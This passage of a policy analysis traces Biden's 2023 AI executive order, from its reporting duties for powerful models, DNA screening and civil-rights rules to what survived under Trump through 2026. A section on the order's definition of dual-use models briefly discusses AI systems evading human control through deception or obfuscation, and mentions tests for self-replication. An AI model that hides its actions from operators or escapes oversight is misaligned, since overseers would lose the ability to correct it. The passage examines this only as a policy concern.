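On 12 September, Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that eight more companies had joined the voluntary commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) shows that the wording had changed slightly. Each newcomer's promises applied to models more powerful than its own best one, which made sense for firms that were not trying to build the world's most powerful model. They also had to test for a danger only where it was relevant to the model, so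 a maker of image software could skip tests for biological weapons risks.

### The Oval Office review

On Thursday 26 October, Biden gathered his aides in the Oval Office to go through the draft order. They had planned for 30 minutes, but the meeting lasted 70, Boak and O'Brien reported. That week he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the choice of a new Speaker of the House. He had been similarly patient in San Francisco in June, when he told his guests, "Take as long as you need."

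The extra 40 minutes are good evidence that Biden was interested, but nobody has said publicly what he asked or whether he changed anything. He signed the order four days later, and officials need months to clear a document that instructs dozens of agencies, so at that stage he was probably adjusting details rather than choosing between major policies.

### What the largest developers had to report

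The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It consists mostly of instructions to agencies to write reports, guidance or rules. Its firmest demand on companies rests on the Defense Production Act. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to report:

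- what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the work from attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model did in safety tests, and what the company had done about any dangers.

NIST was to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not run such tests had no results to report. This part of the order also did not let the government block a release if the results were alarming.

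The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, unless Commerce chose a different limit. Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, so the rule, like the July promises, targeted the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters presumably thought a small biology model could be more useful to a weapon maker than a much larger chatbot.

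Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 calculations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 limit in a million seconds, or about 12 days, though real training runs are less efficient. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. These measures applied the argument by Buchanan and his colleagues that officials could track AI through computing power.

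### The clause on human control

The order's term for these models is "dual-use foundation models". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added guardrails.

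The definition gives three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

That clause is the closest the order comes to addressing loss of control, but it is unclear who does the evading. It could be an AI system that hides what it is doing from its operators, as many of the worried scientists feared, or a criminal who uses AI to avoid detection. The other two examples concern people misusing AI, which slightly favors the second reading. But "human control" would be an odd way to describe police or regulators supervising another human, so the clause probably refers to the AI.

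Someone involved in the drafting therefore took loss of control seriously enough to put it into a legal text. But the clause only helps define which models companies must report, and creates no duty of its own. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the computing limits determined which models those were.

### Biological weapons

Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and told it to recommend rules for the models involved. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biological risks from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

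The most practical measure concerned screening DNA orders. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone who had used AI to design a pathogen might need to do the same. A supplier that checks who is buying and screens orders for dangerous sequences could stop an attack regardless of which AI model the attacker had used.

OSTP had 180 days to write a framework for this screening. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund life sciences research had to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers could refuse to screen, but they would lose a lot of customers. An attacker without a federal grant could still go to a supplier that did not screen.

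The nine organizations that wrote to Biden in August had wanted him to require recipients of federal grants to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The order attaches conditions to funding for biologists, but it does not require police departments to follow the Blueprint in return for grants.

### Civil rights, work and fraud

The civil-rights groups got much of their main demand, that Biden make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to write rules for the government's own use of AI. These had to include minimum practices drawn partly from the Blueprint, such as checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency was using AI, and having a human reconsider bad decisions. The rules would not cover national security systems. Sullivan and Reed were to oversee a separate memorandum on those.

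The order required the attorney general to report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, prisons, police surveillance and crime prediction, and to recommend limits. It never mentions facial recognition by name, although that is the civil-rights harm best documented as a subject of Biden's meetings.

Other provisions required guidance on how existing law applied to AI. The housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on discrimination by tenant-screening programs and online housing advertisements. The Labor Department had a year to do the same for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. Two departments had 180 days to advise states on automated systems for public benefits, including how applicants could appeal to a human.

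Biden's measures for workers consisted of studies and guidance. He asked for one report on AI's effects on the labor market and another on how the government could support people who lost their jobs. The Labor Department was to write best practices for employers, which other agencies would then consider encouraging. It also had to remind companies that they must still pay staff for every hour worked when they use AI to monitor them.

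Biden mostly encouraged others to act on fraud. Presidents have traditionally avoided giving direct orders to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The order therefore only "encouraged" the FCC to consider measures against AI robocalls, and it set no deadline.

Watermarking was one of the order's slowest and weakest remedies, though it addressed the danger that Biden described most vividly. Commerce had 240 days to report on the available techniques and another 180 to write guidance, and OMB then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label the government's own content. If each office had used all its time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after Biden left office. The order did not require companies to watermark anything.

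The table lists the main provisions and the concerns behind them. The people in the second column raised those concerns with Biden, with Harris or White House staff, or in public.

| Concern | Who raised it | Provision | Whom it bound | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities in the largest models | Prabhakar, Buchanan; on loss of control, scientists Biden did not name | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Companies | 90 days |
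| Biological weapons | Prabhakar, Buchanan | Screening of DNA orders | Agencies, and through them grant recipients | 180 days, then 180 more |
| Cyberattacks | Prabhakar, Buchanan | Cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs | Companies, once Commerce had made rules | 90 days to propose rules |
| Deepfakes | Reed, Tristan Harris | Guidance on watermarks; labels on government content | Agencies | 240 days, then 180, then 180 |
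| Fraud and cloned voices | Reed, Prabhakar | Encouragement to regulators | Nobody | None |
| Bias in the government's own AI | Reeve Givens, ACLU | Minimum practices | Agencies | 150 days for OMB's rules |
| Policing and courts | Buolamwini, ACLU | Report recommending limits | Agencies | 365 days |
| Housing | Prabhakar, Buolamwini | Guidance on tenant screening and advertising | Agencies; companies only under existing law | 180 days |
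| Public benefits | Guests at Harris's July meeting | Plan and guidance for states | Agencies | 180 days |
| Hiring | Wiley, Buolamwini | Guidance for federal contractors | Agencies; contractors only under existing law | 365 days |
| Job losses and monitoring at work | Union leaders | Reports and best practices | Agencies | 180 days |
| Academics' lack of computing power | Li, Reich | Pilot of the National AI Research Resource | Agencies | 90 days |
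| Visas for AI experts | Etzioni | Faster processing and a review of the rules | Agencies | 90 to 180 days |

### Did catastrophic risk get the strongest tools?

The executive order emphasized safety and security risks over bias in what it required of companies. Only its provisions on powerful models and large computing clusters placed new, compulsory duties on private firms. In July, the companies had promised to test for bias as well as for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. The order required them to report the results of a very similar list of tests, but without bias. It also devoted more space to safety and security, at about eight pages, than to civil rights, at about three, or workers, at about one, although the safety section also covers deepfakes.

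The deadlines are weaker evidence. According to Boak and O'Brien, an official told reporters before the signing that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines. The reporting duty was due within 90 days, but so were the research pilot, the first visa changes and a meeting of the heads of federal civil-rights offices.

The reporting requirement was also mild, because the order did not stop a company from releasing a model after telling the government that it was good at designing weapons. The rules for federal agencies went further in one respect, because OMB later told agencies to stop using AI that did not comply. The strongest measures on companies therefore dealt with catastrophic risk, while those on the government dealt with people's rights and everyday safety.

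Of the catastrophic risks, Biden acted mostly on misuse. His executive order covers loss of control only in one ambiguous clause and a mention of self-replication. It includes neither the pause in training nor the licensing system that people worried about extinction had publicly proposed.

Biden's executive order gave some groups much more than others. Almost everyone who had lobbied him could find a relevant paragraph in it, and Li, Reich and Etzioni could find something close to what they had asked for. But a paragraph that tells an agency to write a report matters much less than one that tells a company to hand over its test results. By that measure, workers and fraud victims did badly. The civil-rights groups also failed to get the same rules for intelligence agencies as for everyone else.

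The gaps that officials had found in existing law explain much of this pattern. Biden could use the Defense Production Act to fill the gap on powerful models, but he had no equally obvious power to make companies watermark their products or keep their workers.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The research resource is the clearest example of why the order's contents don't prove that the briefings influenced it. Li and Reich asked Biden for the resource in June 2023, and four months later he ordered a pilot. But the order cites the recommendations of the federal task force on which Li had sat, so she may have had more influence through the task force's January report than through her few minutes with the president.

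It is also hard to tell whether Etzioni's request for easier immigration influenced the order. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to "continue" modernizing the H-1B visa, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners, so officials had started at least part of this work before the order, and perhaps before Etzioni raised it.

The reporting duty seems to have come partly from the July commitments that Biden's staff had negotiated with the companies, since the two lists of tests match closely. The companies probably also shaped the emphasis on protecting model weights, which are among their most valuable property. After their leaders visited in May, the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request.

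Executives, civil-rights lawyers and people who feared extinction all wanted companies to test models before release, so nobody can tell from the order's text whose argument worked. The White House also chose most of Biden's guests. If his aides invited people who already agreed with their plans, the order would match the guests' advice even if Biden had learned nothing from them.

Better evidence would be a draft that changed after a particular meeting, a note in Biden's handwriting on a decision memo, or an aide's recollection that he had asked for a provision. Watermarking comes closest, because Biden publicly asked for it six weeks before the companies promised it. But his aides may have planned the policy first and then shown him deepfakes to explain it.

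### The 2024 rules

OMB issued its rules for agencies on 28 March 2024, the last day of Biden's 150-day deadline. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers two kinds of AI, defined by their effects on people's rights and physical safety rather than by extinction risk. "Rights-impacting" AI is a main basis for decisions such as who receives a benefit, and "safety-impacting" AI includes systems that help run a power grid.

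For both kinds, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, get an independent review, and keep monitoring the system. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to consult the people it affected and check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for its decisions. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet these requirements, and after that they had to stop using any AI that did not comply.

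An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical work, and OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies. The ACLU warned that exceptions for sensitive law enforcement information could undermine the rules, and complained that the rules did not cover state agencies, even those that received federal money. The groups had asked Biden to close much the same gaps in 2023.

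### What survived the change of president?

The Republican platform for the 2024 election promised to repeal the October order, describing it as an obstacle to innovation. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a legal reference page, he did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which also revoked dozens of other items.

That removed Biden's instructions but not everything agencies had already done to carry them out, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Three days later, Trump ordered a review of all those actions (Federal Register, 2025). OMB's 2024 rules stayed in place until April 2025.

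Their replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), kept more of Biden's policy than Trump's criticism of it suggested. OMB merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, which still includes systems that affect civil rights, housing, credit and jobs. Agencies must still test these systems, assess their effects on civil rights, provide human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. They must stop using any system that does not comply. But MeriTalk reported that officials now described the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

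The most important loss was the separate duty to compare a system's performance across demographic groups. Buolamwini's research showed that a facial recognition program can do well on average while often failing for darker-skinned women. The 2024 rules required agencies to look for that gap. Under the 2025 rules, an agency must plan for any unlawful discrimination it expects, but it could miss the problem if it tests only average performance.

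Outside the government's own systems, the Trump administration turned against rules on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenging a Colorado law on the subject, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Trump at first dropped Biden's approach to catastrophic risk but later returned to part of it. On 2 June 2026 he signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A legal analysis on Mondaq called the order a "notable departure" for his administration.

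Under this order, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how good they are at cyberattacks. This improves on Biden's approach because officials can examine the model itself instead of reading a company's test results, and they judge it by what it can do instead of how much computing power went into it. But participation is voluntary, at least officially, and the order rules out using the framework to create a licensing requirement.

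Catastrophic risk therefore remained more of a presidential priority than civil rights did, though mainly as a concern about cyberattacks. Binding rules for federal agencies still address civil rights, but with less focus on unequal treatment. Trump's 2026 order does not mention discrimination, biological weapons or loss of control.
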